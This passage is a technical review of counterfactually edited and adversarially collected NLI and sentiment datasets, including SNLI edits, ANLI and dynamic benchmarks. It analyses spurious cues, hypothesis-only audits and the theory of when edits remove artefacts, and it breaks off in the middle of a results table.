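The dataset of Kaushik and colleagues contains both kinds of edit. A hypothesis-only classifier they trained on 8,330 original SNLI pairs scored 60.2% on SNLI test examples. The same classifier trained on their 8,330 original and edited pairs scored 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label, so the edits had removed most but not all of the signal. This second classifier scored 43.2% on the edited hypotheses, which means the hypotheses that workers had rewritten still contained some information about their labels.

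Training on the edited pairs without the originals lowered the SNLI score to 32.4%, about chance. This makes the edits look slightly more effective than they are, because the original hypotheses in those pairs appear only with new labels. Their cues therefore point to the wrong labels and can cancel the cues in the rewritten hypotheses.

Premise edits also severely test a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. One such classifier, trained on all of SNLI, scored 69.0% on original examples and 15.4% on those with edited premises. Each hypothesis appears twice in the edited set, once with each of the two labels it did not originally have. The classifier gives the same answer both times, so it gets both wrong if it predicts the original label and one right if it predicts another. It predicted another label for 31% of the original examples, so it should score half of that, 15.5%, on the edited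 set.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on film reviews. It gave large weights to words such as "will", "my" and "script" when trained on only the original reviews or only the edited ones. Editors had not changed these words, so they stopped being predictive in the combined data.

A model can still learn other spurious cues after the hypotheses are balanced. Word overlap depends on both sentences, and workers could make it a stronger cue by copying words from the hypothesis into the premise whenever they need an entailment. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* also warns that workers told to avoid negation may find another easy way to write a contradiction, which becomes the new cue.

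### Competency problems

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) used this kind of balance to define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label by itself. Every word should then occur equally often with each label, which means one third of the time for each of SNLI's three labels. They argue that all correlations between simple features and labels are spurious in tasks that require understanding language.

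Gardner and colleagues count even the link between "amazing" and praise as spurious. They accept that reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, and that a program built to sort reviews should use this. But a competent reader knows that the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and doesn't decide on the word alone. If the aim is to test whether a machine understands how sentences express opinions, the machine can use the correlation to pass without that understanding.

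They model the habits of writers as selective rejection. A writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever a certain word occurs with the less expected label, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. With two labels, the share of the expected label among examples containing the word becomes:

share = 1 / (2 − r)

With no rejection the share is one half, with r = 1/2 it is two thirds, and with r = 1 the word always has the same label. The formula simplifies how people write, but it is useful because the share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more examples from the same writers will have the same bias. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but it does not remove habits that come from shared instructions or culture.

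To find the affected words, Gardner and colleagues use a z-test, which compares the observed share of a label with the share expected under balance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the expected share and n the number of times the word occurs. Suppose a word occurs 900 times in SNLI, 40% of them in contradictions. That share exceeds the expected one third by 0.067, and the standard error is 0.0157, so z is about 4.2. If the word occurred only 100 times, the same share would give a z of 1.4, which is unremarkable.

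SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so some will deviate by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the required z to about 5. The example word's z of 4.2 would be strong evidence if the word had been chosen in advance, but it falls below this threshold. With the same 40% share, the word would need roughly 1,230 occurrences to pass.

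Unlike pointwise mutual information, the z-test takes frequency into account from the start, and it picks out common words with a slight skew. The two words with the highest z for "neutral" are "for" and "to". However, z depends on both the strength of a cue and the amount of data. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole, and they take this to confirm that larger datasets have more artefacts. That is correct by their definition, which requires statistical significance. But the smaller sample comes from the same writers, so its correlations should be about as strong, only harder to detect.

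Slight skews do seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a pretrained model trained on SNLI, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round. For each label, the model gave that label a higher probability for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they point out, one-word inputs are very unnatural. A model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

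### When edits remove artefacts

Gardner and colleagues also asked what happens to a biased dataset when people edit its examples and then label the results. Two quantities matter in their analysis. Edit sensitivity, s, is the probability that the label changes, given that a certain feature is present in the edited example. The other quantity, e, is the probability that the edit adds or removes the feature. They proved that, for a task with two labels, the edited examples are free of bias on that feature in exactly three cases:

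- the original data had no bias on it
- the edit always adds or removes the feature (e = 1)
- the label changes exactly half the time (s = 1/2)

In the first case there is nothing to repair. The second case would require an editor to insert every word the text lacks, which makes no sense for language. The practical advice is therefore to change the label in about half of the edits.

This is consistent with the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, whose editors changed the label every time, because the dataset also keeps the originals. Suppose 70% of the originals containing a certain word are positive, and the editors leave the word in place. If they change the label in a fraction s of the reviews, the positive share among the edited copies is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s. This is 50% if they change half the labels, but 30% if they change all of them, which reverses the bias. Combining those copies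 with an equal number of originals brings the share back to 50%. Always changing the label therefore removes the bias if each copy is paired with its original, but not if a model is trained on the copies alone.

Two sets of expert edits are consistent with this theory. In BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median edit sensitivity was 0.43, and nearly all words in the edited questions fell within the range expected by chance. For IMDb reviews, where the experts always changed the label, the edited reviews as a group were about as skewed as the originals.

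The proof assumes that the chance of changing the label does not depend on which word the editor changes. Gardner and colleagues call this unrealistic for any edits that people make. In the 60 insertions of "not", for example, the inserted word itself changes the label. An editor who works this way can introduce a bias into data that had none. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guideline and recommend that researchers count words and label changes during editing.

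Edited pairs also help in a way that word counts don't measure. An ordinary sample almost never contains two texts that differ in a single word, so it provides little evidence about which small changes alter the label. A learner biased toward simple rules may then learn one in which small changes rarely matter. An original and its edited copy show how one such change affects the label. Gardner and colleagues relate this to the "sensitivity" of a Boolean function, which counts how many single changes to an input would change the output, but they note that no precise version exists yet for a sample of sentences.

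### Which correlations are spurious?

The premise that every correlation between a word and a label is spurious drew objections within a year. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" preserves the opinion, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on other data than one that relies on "amazing".

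Eisenstein also shows that a perfectly balanced language would be strange. In his toy grammar, a favourable review combines either a plain verb with praise ("was delicious") or a negated verb with criticism ("wasn't disappointing"). An unfavourable one says "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If 90% of both kinds use the plain verb, a model can't infer the opinion from negation alone, but "delicious" appears in 90% of favourable reviews and only 10% of unfavourable ones. To make both the verb and the adjective uninformative, half of all favourable reviews would have to say "wasn't disappointing". The imbalance in real reviews can therefore be explained without assuming that annotators were careless.

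Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. Negation in NLI is often necessary but seldom sufficient. A reader needs the "not" to tell whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts its premise, but the word alone doesn't determine the label.

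Balancing the labels affects irrelevant and necessary features differently. Joshi and colleagues tested an irrelevant feature, "!!" added to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses, and a necessary one, word overlap. In each case they balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested it on both groups. The exclamation marks made little difference. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label during training. Recognising an entailment between nearly identical sentences may only require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week". With little overlap, the model may need to know that northern Canada is cold, which it can't learn from balanced labels alone.

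Removing the feature altogether is worse. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed from the model's internal representation the information a linear classifier could use to detect word overlap. Once overlap was hard to detect, accuracy fell sharply on the rarer combinations, such as pairs with high overlap but no entailment. Removing the exclamation marks in the same way lowered accuracy only slightly. A model should therefore use negation and overlap, the two best-known artefacts in NLI, together with the rest of the sentence, and counterexamples should aim to teach it to do so.

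A different objection is that balancing can remove too little or too much. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard of *Competency Problems*. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then mislabel "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it would also remove the information that "not" reverses "good". In general, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text occurs equally often with each label, no model can learn anything.

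Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader without further context should assume so. A dataset balanced to remove this correlation leaves a model without a sensible default. When the context is insufficient, they would rather have models decline to answer. They gave a version of RoBERTa trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. It answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence.

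These objections weaken the general principle more than the case for editing premises. Premise edits balance every combination of words within the hypothesis but leave the task intact, because the label of an NLI pair depends on how the two sentences relate. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalisation. Choosing which shortcuts to remove requires judgement, because word counts alone are not enough to settle the choice.

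### Complete and incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small linear model to study what happens when editors change only some of the words that matter. The label y is +1 or −1. A robust feature has the same relation to the label everywhere, while a spurious feature's relation to the label may change at test time. In the simplest version there is one feature of each kind, and given y, each has mean y and variance 1.

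A linear model predicts the label as a × robust + b × spurious, and training picks the weights with the smallest squared error. Over the whole dataset, each feature has variance 2, one part from the label and one from noise. The covariance between the two features is 1, as is the covariance of each with the label. The best weights therefore satisfy:

2a + b = 1
a + 2b = 1

The solution is a = b = 1/3. The two features look the same in the training data, so training does not favor the robust one.

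Now an editor copies every example and gives the copy the opposite label. The editor changes the robust feature to match the new label, subtracting 2 from positive examples and adding 2 to negative ones, and leaves the spurious feature alone. The spurious feature agrees with the label on average in the originals and disagrees by the same amount in the copies, so its covariance with the label is now zero, as is its covariance with the robust feature. The equations become 2a = 1 and 2b = 0, which gives a weight of 1/2 on the robust feature and 0 on the spurious one. The model no longer uses the spurious feature, even though nobody told the editor what it was.

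If there are two robust features and the editor changes only the first, the second keeps its old value while the label reverses, just as the spurious feature does. In the combined data, neither the second robust feature nor the spurious one covaries with the label or with the edited feature. Training therefore gives both a weight of zero, even though the second robust feature is a real reason for the label.

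Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a woman whose two children are eating pizza, which entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." If a worker changes "eating" to "drinking", the model learns from the pair to look at the verb, and the number of children appears irrelevant. The model then misclassifies a test example that changes "two" to "three". In the extreme case, if workers turned every entailment into a non-entailment by inserting a negation, the model would rely on negation alone. Joshi and He found a stronger link between negation and contradiction in the edited SNLI data than in the original data.

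Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which training on incompletely edited data produces a larger error than training on the originals. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and those of an ideal model, which uses all the robust features and no spurious ones. At test time the spurious features are pure noise. The means of the robust features form a vector of length 1, as do those of the spurious features, and all variances are 1. Let m be the share of the robust signal that the editors change, measured as the squared length of the changed part of the robust vector. Training on the incompletely edited data gives the larger error if m is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

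The proof in the appendix contains a slip that affects this number. It treats the average product of the edited and unedited robust features as zero. Both depend on the label, so they rise and fall together and the average is not zero. With the missing term restored, the errors are:

error after ordinary training = 1/6
error after incomplete edits = (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

The second is larger only if m is below 1/2. At m = 0.6 it is 0.125, so the edits help, whereas the published threshold implies that they hurt. This does not affect the qualitative conclusion that editors who change less than half of the robust signal can leave a model worse off than if they had done nothing.

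The threshold also depends on how badly the shortcut fails at test time. If the spurious features point the wrong way rather than being noise, the error of ordinary training rises from 1/6 to 7/18. Incomplete edits then do worse than ordinary training only if m is below 1/8. Edited data are therefore more likely to help when the spurious features point the wrong way than when they are noise.

In the model, every editor changes the same features, but real editors differ. In the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, two people who edited the same review agreed on only about a quarter of the positions they changed. Suppose there are two equally strong robust features, each with mean 1 as before, and half of the edits change the first and half the second. The same kind of calculation gives each robust feature a weight of 2/7 and the spurious one −1/7. Both robust features therefore keep a positive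 weight, with a mild bias against the spurious one. The edits need to vary across the whole dataset, but no single worker needs to change everything.

### Shortcuts and noisy evidence

In Joshi and He's model, the label produces the features, and the spurious feature is useful because it provides additional evidence about the label. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, also considered the reverse case, in which the text determines the label. A hidden common factor influences two features, but only the first causes the label. Linear regression then gives the second a weight of zero because the first already contains all the relevant information, so on this account a model shouldn't need shortcuts.

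That changes if the model observes the causal feature imperfectly. Set every coefficient and every variance in their equations to 1, and let v be the variance of the measurement noise on the causal feature. The weights become:

causal feature: 3 / (3 + 2v)
spurious feature: v / (3 + 2v)

Without noise, the weights on the causal and spurious features are 1 and 0. With v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise grows they approach 0 and 0.5. The spurious feature helps because it carries information about the common factor, and so about the part of the causal feature that the noise hides. Noise on the spurious feature has the opposite effect. If v = 1 and the spurious feature also has noise of variance 1, its weight falls from 0.2 to 0.125 and the causal feature's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.625.

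Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents a sentence's meaning imperfectly, and that this acts like measurement noise even though the text itself is not noisy. The model relies on cues such as "horror" because they are easier to detect than sarcasm. Edited copies break the connection between the causal feature and the common factor. The spurious feature then carries no information about the label, so its weight is zero even if the causal feature remains noisy.

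Replacing words in the training data with random ones would test this account. If the words that editors change correspond to the causal feature, replacing those words should make models rely more on shortcuts and do worse on data from other sources. Replacing the remaining words should make models rely less on shortcuts, which should lower accuracy on familiar data but help, or at least hurt less, on data from other sources.

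The results for reviews mostly matched the first prediction. A support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, trained on 1,700 original IMDb reviews scored 87.8% on IMDb and 79.9% on reviews from Yelp, a site that covers restaurants and other businesses. When random words replaced all the words that editors had changed, accuracy fell by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced all the other words instead, it fell by about 10 points on IMDb and rose by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT lost 31.4 points on Yelp when the edited words were replaced and 13.6 when the rest were, so it showed the expected difference but no improvement. The pattern disappeared when an automatic method based on the model's attention chose the words to replace.

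The NLI experiment used words that annotators had highlighted as the reasons for a label, so it tests human judgement about relevant words but not the edits. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent when all words of one kind in its training data are replaced with random words.

| Test data | No noise | Noise in highlighted words | Noise in other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 |
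| MultiNLI, matched | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 77.9 | 52.5 | 72.8 |

Noise in the other words lowered accuracy on MultiNLI too, by 4.8 and 5.1 points, slightly less than the 6.2 points on SNLI. To have enough words to replace, Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these pairs had more highlighted than unhighlighted words. Noise in the highlighted words therefore often destroyed more of the text, which makes the large gap between the two kinds of noise less informative than it looks. The experiments support the idea that people can pick out the words that matter across sources, but they give weaker support to the idea that the remaining words mostly carry harmful shortcuts.

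### Fooling a model that then changes

The theory of edits relies on pairs of examples that differ only in what the editor changed, but an adversarial example is not part of such a pair. It shows that one model, with its particular parameters, gave the wrong answer once. Retraining produces different parameters, and many rules can fit the example, including new shortcuts.

The count of "not" also illustrates this. Suppose a fixed model answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains the word. Every example with "not" that it gets wrong must then be an entailment or neutral. If researchers add 110 such examples to the original 100, the 70 contradictions make up one third of the total, and "not" no longer helps predict the label. If they add 250, the share falls to 20%, and "not" becomes evidence against contradiction. If a model were trained on the adversarial examples alone, none of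 its training examples with "not" would be contradictions. Writers have no reason to stop producing these examples, because the fixed model keeps getting them wrong.

Retraining between rounds can correct such an overshoot, since writers can then exploit the new rule. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compares a static model with one retrained between rounds, over 20 rounds of NLI collection. Workers fooled the static model at a roughly constant rate, but fooled the retrained model less often over time. The retrained model had therefore become harder for these workers to fool, though it could still have relied on shortcuts.

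Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out what repeated rounds can guarantee under generous assumptions. The assumptions are that a perfect classifier exists, that writers can draw at random from all the current model's errors, and that training always produces a model whose error on its training distribution is at most ε. After each round, researchers mix the original data and all the errors found so far in equal parts and train again.

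Suppose ε = 5% and the original data represent the whole task. The first model is wrong on at most 5% of examples. The second trains on a mixture of half original data and half errors of the first model. Its error on the mixture is at most 5%, so even if all its mistakes fall in one half, it is wrong on at most 10% of that half. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, of all examples. With a third model trained in the same way, a majority vote is wrong only where at least two of the three models are wrong, and Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote's error is of the order of ε².

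This guarantee applies to the vote, but the second model by itself could err on up to 10% of the original examples, twice as many as the first, because its training allowed its errors to fall mostly on those examples. Researchers who retrain and keep only the newest model, as they usually do, have no such guarantee that it is better than the previous one.

More rounds do not necessarily help. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, there are tasks on which the vote's error can stay at or above ε²/8. Each new batch shrinks the share of the earlier ones in the mixture, so the next model can misclassify examples that earlier models got right without exceeding its permitted error. In 50 simulated runs on SNLI, they used only examples that a base model had already classified correctly, so that zero error was possible. The vote's average error still levelled off above zero.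 A scheme that combines three such three-round processes reduces the error to the order of ε³ but needs nine rounds of collection.

These are worst cases, and results in practice may be better. *Dynabench* (2021), which introduced the platform of that name, cites several studies in which adversarial data improved models other than the one the writers had attacked. The paper still cautions that although a model in the loop is obviously useful for evaluation, it is less clear that the resulting data are useful for training in general.

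Wrong labels make the problem worse. No model can predict random labels, so examples that have them keep appearing among the errors, and writers keep returning them to the training data. Shirali and colleagues show that once the randomly labelled share of the data exceeds ε, such examples can grow to a substantial part of the training mixture, however rare they were at first. Verifying labels, as was done for ANLI, is a safeguard against this.

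## Audits of the finished datasets

A counterexample dataset can weaken a cue, leave it unchanged or create a new one, so researchers audit the finished data. They pick a cue they already suspect, such as negation, or one part of the input, such as the hypothesis, and measure how well it predicts the label. A low result means that this cue is weak, but another cue that nobody has thought of may have taken its place.

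### How artefacts escape the hypothesis-only test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made this point with two deliberately broken versions of SNLI. For the first, they made three copies of every pair, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance on this version, because each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, but a model given both sentences can copy the premise. A premise-only classifier would expose this flaw, so in the second version they hid the label in two code words, one in each sentence. Each code word occurs with every label, and only the combination identifies the right one, so a classifier given either sentence alone fails.

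SNLI pairs with edited premises have the same structure as the version with copied hypotheses, so a hypothesis-only classifier must do badly on them no matter what cues the editors left in the premises.

Ordinary SNLI also contains cues that a hypothesis-only test misses. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, a word that should be useless to a human reader. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one example that the added noun corrected, the premise describes a boy "smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but the model given the word "camera" correctly answered "contradiction", presumably because people in SNLI's captions often smile at cameras.

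### ANLI's hypotheses

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without the premises. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on ANLI's three test sets, where chance is 33%. "All" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI together.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Both sentences | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| All | Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
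| SNLI and MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
| ANLI | Both sentences | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 |
| ANLI | Hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 |

One reading is that cues remain in the hypotheses. Nie and colleagues accept this in a footnote, where they describe hypothesis-only accuracy as slightly above chance and suggest that contradictions may still contain more negation. "Slightly" understates the result for round 1, where the classifier trained on ANLI beats chance by almost 18 points.

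ANLI also has cues that differ from those in the older corpora. A classifier that learned its cues from SNLI and MultiNLI does no better than chance on ANLI, partly because an example entered the test sets only if it fooled a model trained on those corpora. But a classifier trained on ANLI's own hypotheses does well above chance, so an audit that checked only for the older cues would have missed the new ones.

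Some of this signal may be legitimate. The hypothesis that a lamppost was stationary is very likely true regardless of the news story, and a classifier that uses this general knowledge isn't exploiting a quirk of the writer. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a classifier relies on such knowledge or on artefacts.

The later rounds may instead have been too hard for the full model. Adding the premise raises accuracy by 24 points in round 1, but by only 2.6 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. With 1,000 to 1,200 test examples per round, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two smaller gains could be noise. Nie and colleagues considered whether bad training data caused the small gains, but rejected this because RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored about 86% on MultiNLI. They concluded that the test sets were too difficult for the best models to beat a hypothesis-only classifier.

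The two readings are compatible, because RoBERTa may have got most of its 44% in round 3 from cues in the hypotheses and failed on nearly everything that required the premise. Checking this would require knowing whether the full model and the hypothesis-only model get the same examples right.

Later results support the view that the premises contained information RoBERTa couldn't use. In their analysis of ANLI's development sets, Williams and colleagues tested ALBERT-XXLarge after training it on the same four datasets. Depending on the type of inference, it gave the correct label an average probability of 50% to 58% in round 2 and 52% to 57% in round 3, compared with 47% to 54% and 40% to 49% for RoBERTa. The comparison is only suggestive, because these are probabilities rather than accuracies and a hypothesis-only ALBERT might also have improved on a hypothesis-only RoBERTa. RoBERTa was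 also at a disadvantage, since writers had chosen the examples in these rounds to fool it.

Another check uses the test examples by writers whose work never appears in the training data. RoBERTa scored four points lower on these than on the whole test set. Nie and colleagues call this gap negligible, but their results for other training sets make it look more meaningful. When RoBERTa was trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 31.1% on the whole test set and 31.4% on the unseen writers' examples, so those examples were no harder to begin with. The gap grew as ANLI data was added, reaching 2.3 points with two rounds of data and 4.0 with three. BERT's gap likewise grew from zero to 4.2 points.

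This is consistent with the models having learned some habits of ANLI's regular writers, though the effect is modest. Moving from the SNLI and MultiNLI baseline to the full training set improved RoBERTa's score by 22.6 points overall and by 18.3 points, about four-fifths as much, on examples from writers absent from the training data.

### What kinds of inference ANLI contains

Williams and colleagues coded the development sets for 40 types of inference, not for artefacts. An example receives a tag only if a person needs that inference to reach the label, so a number in the text isn't enough for a "numerical" tag.

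In their counts, the type of inference nevertheless predicts the label. In round 1, only 17% of the examples that require numerical reasoning are neutral, compared with 54% of those that require general knowledge or a judgement of plausibility. An even split would put a third of each under every label. Part of this difference follows from the coding rule, because a reader who can't settle a question from the text often falls back on what is plausible. But some types of inference are visible in the hypothesis. In a separate count by Nie and colleagues, 30% of round 1's hypotheses contain a number, against 4% in SNLI and 8% in MultiNLI's matched half. A model could learn that a hypothesis with a number is seldom neutral, so numbers may be one of ANLI's own cues, though the coding can't confirm it.

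The fall in numerical examples in round 3 seems to come almost entirely from the new text sources, so it is poor evidence that retraining removed a weakness. If the models had learned to handle numbers, such examples should have become rarer on Wikipedia passages too. They make up 39.7% of all 2,200 development examples from Wikipedia. Subtracting the first two rounds leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, or 40%, the same as in round 1. The share is only 3.5% in fiction and 10.5% in how-to articles.

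The coding is more trustworthy for some categories than for others. A second expert spent about 35 hours recoding 300 examples and agreed with the first on 72% of decisions about broad categories and 91% of those about narrow ones. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is right only for a tag that applies to half the examples. Chance agreement is higher for a rare tag because both experts leave it off most examples.

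The published counts allow a fairer comparison because they show how often the experts would have agreed by chance. For numerical reasoning, they agreed on 88.6% of examples, where chance would give about 55%. For the broad "reasoning" category, which covers general knowledge and plausibility, they agreed on 59.1%, where chance would give about 54%. The numerical results are therefore more reliable. The first expert applied the "reasoning" tag to 176 of the 300 examples and the second to 226, so the claim that about 60% of ANLI depends on such reasoning relies heavily on one person's judgement, as does the reported link between such reasoning and the neutral label.

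### Edited SNLI pairs

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on Kaushik and colleagues' combined data scores 44.0% on original SNLI examples, nine points above always choosing the most common label. Describing this as not appreciably better than guessing, as they do, overstates the case. They also compare the 44.0% with the 69.0% scored by a hypothesis-only classifier trained on all of SNLI, but about a third of that drop comes from having less training data.

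The same classifier scores at chance (34.5%) on the edited test pairs as a whole. The classifier trained on all of SNLI, artefacts included, scores 34.3% on the same pairs, so a chance-level average on this test set is not evidence that a classifier has learned fewer cues.

Joshi and He checked the two best-known shortcuts in NLI, negation and word overlap, and found that both were stronger in the edited data than in the seed examples. Among hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", contradiction was already the most common label in the seed examples, and its share was larger in the edited data. Among pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the share labeled entailment was also larger in the edited data.

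This is compatible with the fall in hypothesis-only accuracy, because that accuracy is an average over all hypotheses and negation is rare. Nie and colleagues found negation in about 1% of SNLI's hypotheses. If the edits raised this to 3% and every one of those hypotheses was a contradiction, a classifier that used only this cue would score 36.3% instead of 33.3% with balanced labels. When the edits also weaken many other cues, the resulting losses can easily outweigh that three-point gain. Word overlap doesn't affect hypothesis-only accuracy, since a classifier needs both sentences to detect it.

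Because negation is rare, a few edits can also change its correlation with the label. If 1% of the 1,666 seed hypotheses contain a negation, that is about 17 sentences, and a few dozen negations inserted by workers who want a quick contradiction will outnumber them. Joshi and He sorted the edits with automatic rules and found only 200 examples in which a negation had changed, compared with 2,760 in which workers had replaced a short phrase.

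The stronger negation cue appears to have affected models. Joshi and He compared a model trained on the edited data with one trained on the same number of unedited SNLI examples. On the negation stress test of Naik and colleagues, the model trained on edited data scored 49.6% and the other scored 57.5%. Joshi and He also tested both on MultiNLI examples whose hypotheses contain a negation but don't contradict the premise, and the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%. The standard deviations ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

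Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found the same weakness with RoBERTa. Models trained on the seeds plus the edits had five times as much data as models trained on the seeds alone, but did worse on the negation stress test. Huang and colleagues also suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

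Neither test isolates that link completely. Naik and colleagues found that the words the stress test adds can cause errors by making the two sentences less alike. The MultiNLI examples include no contradictions, so a model that answers "contradiction" too often for any reason will score badly on them. Given the label counts, though, a stronger reliance on negation is the most natural explanation for the results.

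There is no comparable evidence for word overlap. On the HANS items where overlap misleads, Joshi and He's models scored below 10% with either kind of training data, and Huang and colleagues set HANS aside because their models stayed below 3%. With scores this low, the test can't show whether the stronger overlap cue made the models worse.

Kaushik and colleagues also worried that, if edited text is recognisable, a model could learn one set of rules for originals and the opposite set for edited copies, and keep its shortcuts in both. They trained classifiers to tell the two apart. BERT was right on 77.3% of film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. In the NLI data, each original has two edited copies, so always answering "edited" is right 66.7% of the time. BERT scored 69.7% on hypotheses and 64.8% on premises. The NLI edits are therefore hard to recognise, at least for BERT, but many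 of the edited reviews are not. This test does not show whether sentiment models use the difference.

The edited data also have less varied wording than ordinary SNLI data. Huang and colleagues counted about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the 8,330 seed and edited pairs, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The seed and edited pairs have about 70% as many distinct sequences of two, three or four words as the ordinary pairs, and 77% as many distinct single words. The 1,666 seeds contain 21,500 of the four-word sequences, so each edited copy adds about three new ones on average.

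Editors who make no unnecessary changes are bound to produce this repetition, which isn't an artefact in itself. A model needs the repeated text to learn which small change altered the label. The drawback is that the 8,330 pairs come from only 1,666 original situations, and any phrase that editors favour makes up a larger share of the new text.

### From cues in the data to cues in the model

A model trained on a dataset with a strong spurious cue may not rely on that cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI. They selected test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artefacts. One researcher then rewrote 300 premises so that a different label applied, and the other checked the results without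 seeing the intended labels. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise has the girl walking an ox in a green field, and the rewritten one has her riding it through the Sahara.

A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences of ordinary SNLI pairs averaged about 73% on the rewritten pairs. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have failed most of them, and a bag-of-words model given both sentences scored 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score warns that models might ignore the premise but doesn't prove that they do. Their results are still consistent with some reliance on cues, since RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test set but only 42% on the pairs that had changed from neutral to entailment.

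*UNMASK*, the 2026 study of automatic shortcut detection, separates the two questions. A language model proposes patterns and writes a short program to detect each one in a text. A pattern that predicts a label in one part of the data must also predict it in another. A second step edits the pattern out of examples without changing their correct label, and measures whether the classifier's probability for the label linked to the pattern falls.

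On MultiNLI, this procedure selected ten patterns, including versions of word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though the odds of contradiction are ten times as high when it is present.

The study used ANLI only as test data, so its results don't show which cues ANLI contains. Running the same procedure on ANLI or the edited SNLI pairs would widen the search well beyond negation and overlap, but only to patterns a short program can detect. It would still miss shortcuts based on topic or style.

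## Training on the existing datasets

To study counterexamples as training data, researchers usually train one copy of a model with them and another without, keep the number of training examples equal if they can, and test both on data from other sources. The source of the test data matters because a model trained on edited reviews should do well on other reviews edited by the same people, even if it still relies on the same spurious correlations. A gain may also not come from the method of collection, because different people wrote the two training sets, often years apart, about different texts and for different pay.

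### ANLI in place of ordinary data

Nie and colleagues made two comparisons, each between RoBERTa models trained on equal amounts of data. In the first, they took a sample of SNLI and MultiNLI and added either 163,000 more pairs from the same corpora or the whole ANLI training set. In the second, they started with all 943,000 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs and replaced about 17% of them with ANLI pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on the development sets.

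| Training data | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched / mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample plus ordinary pairs | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 / 89.7 |
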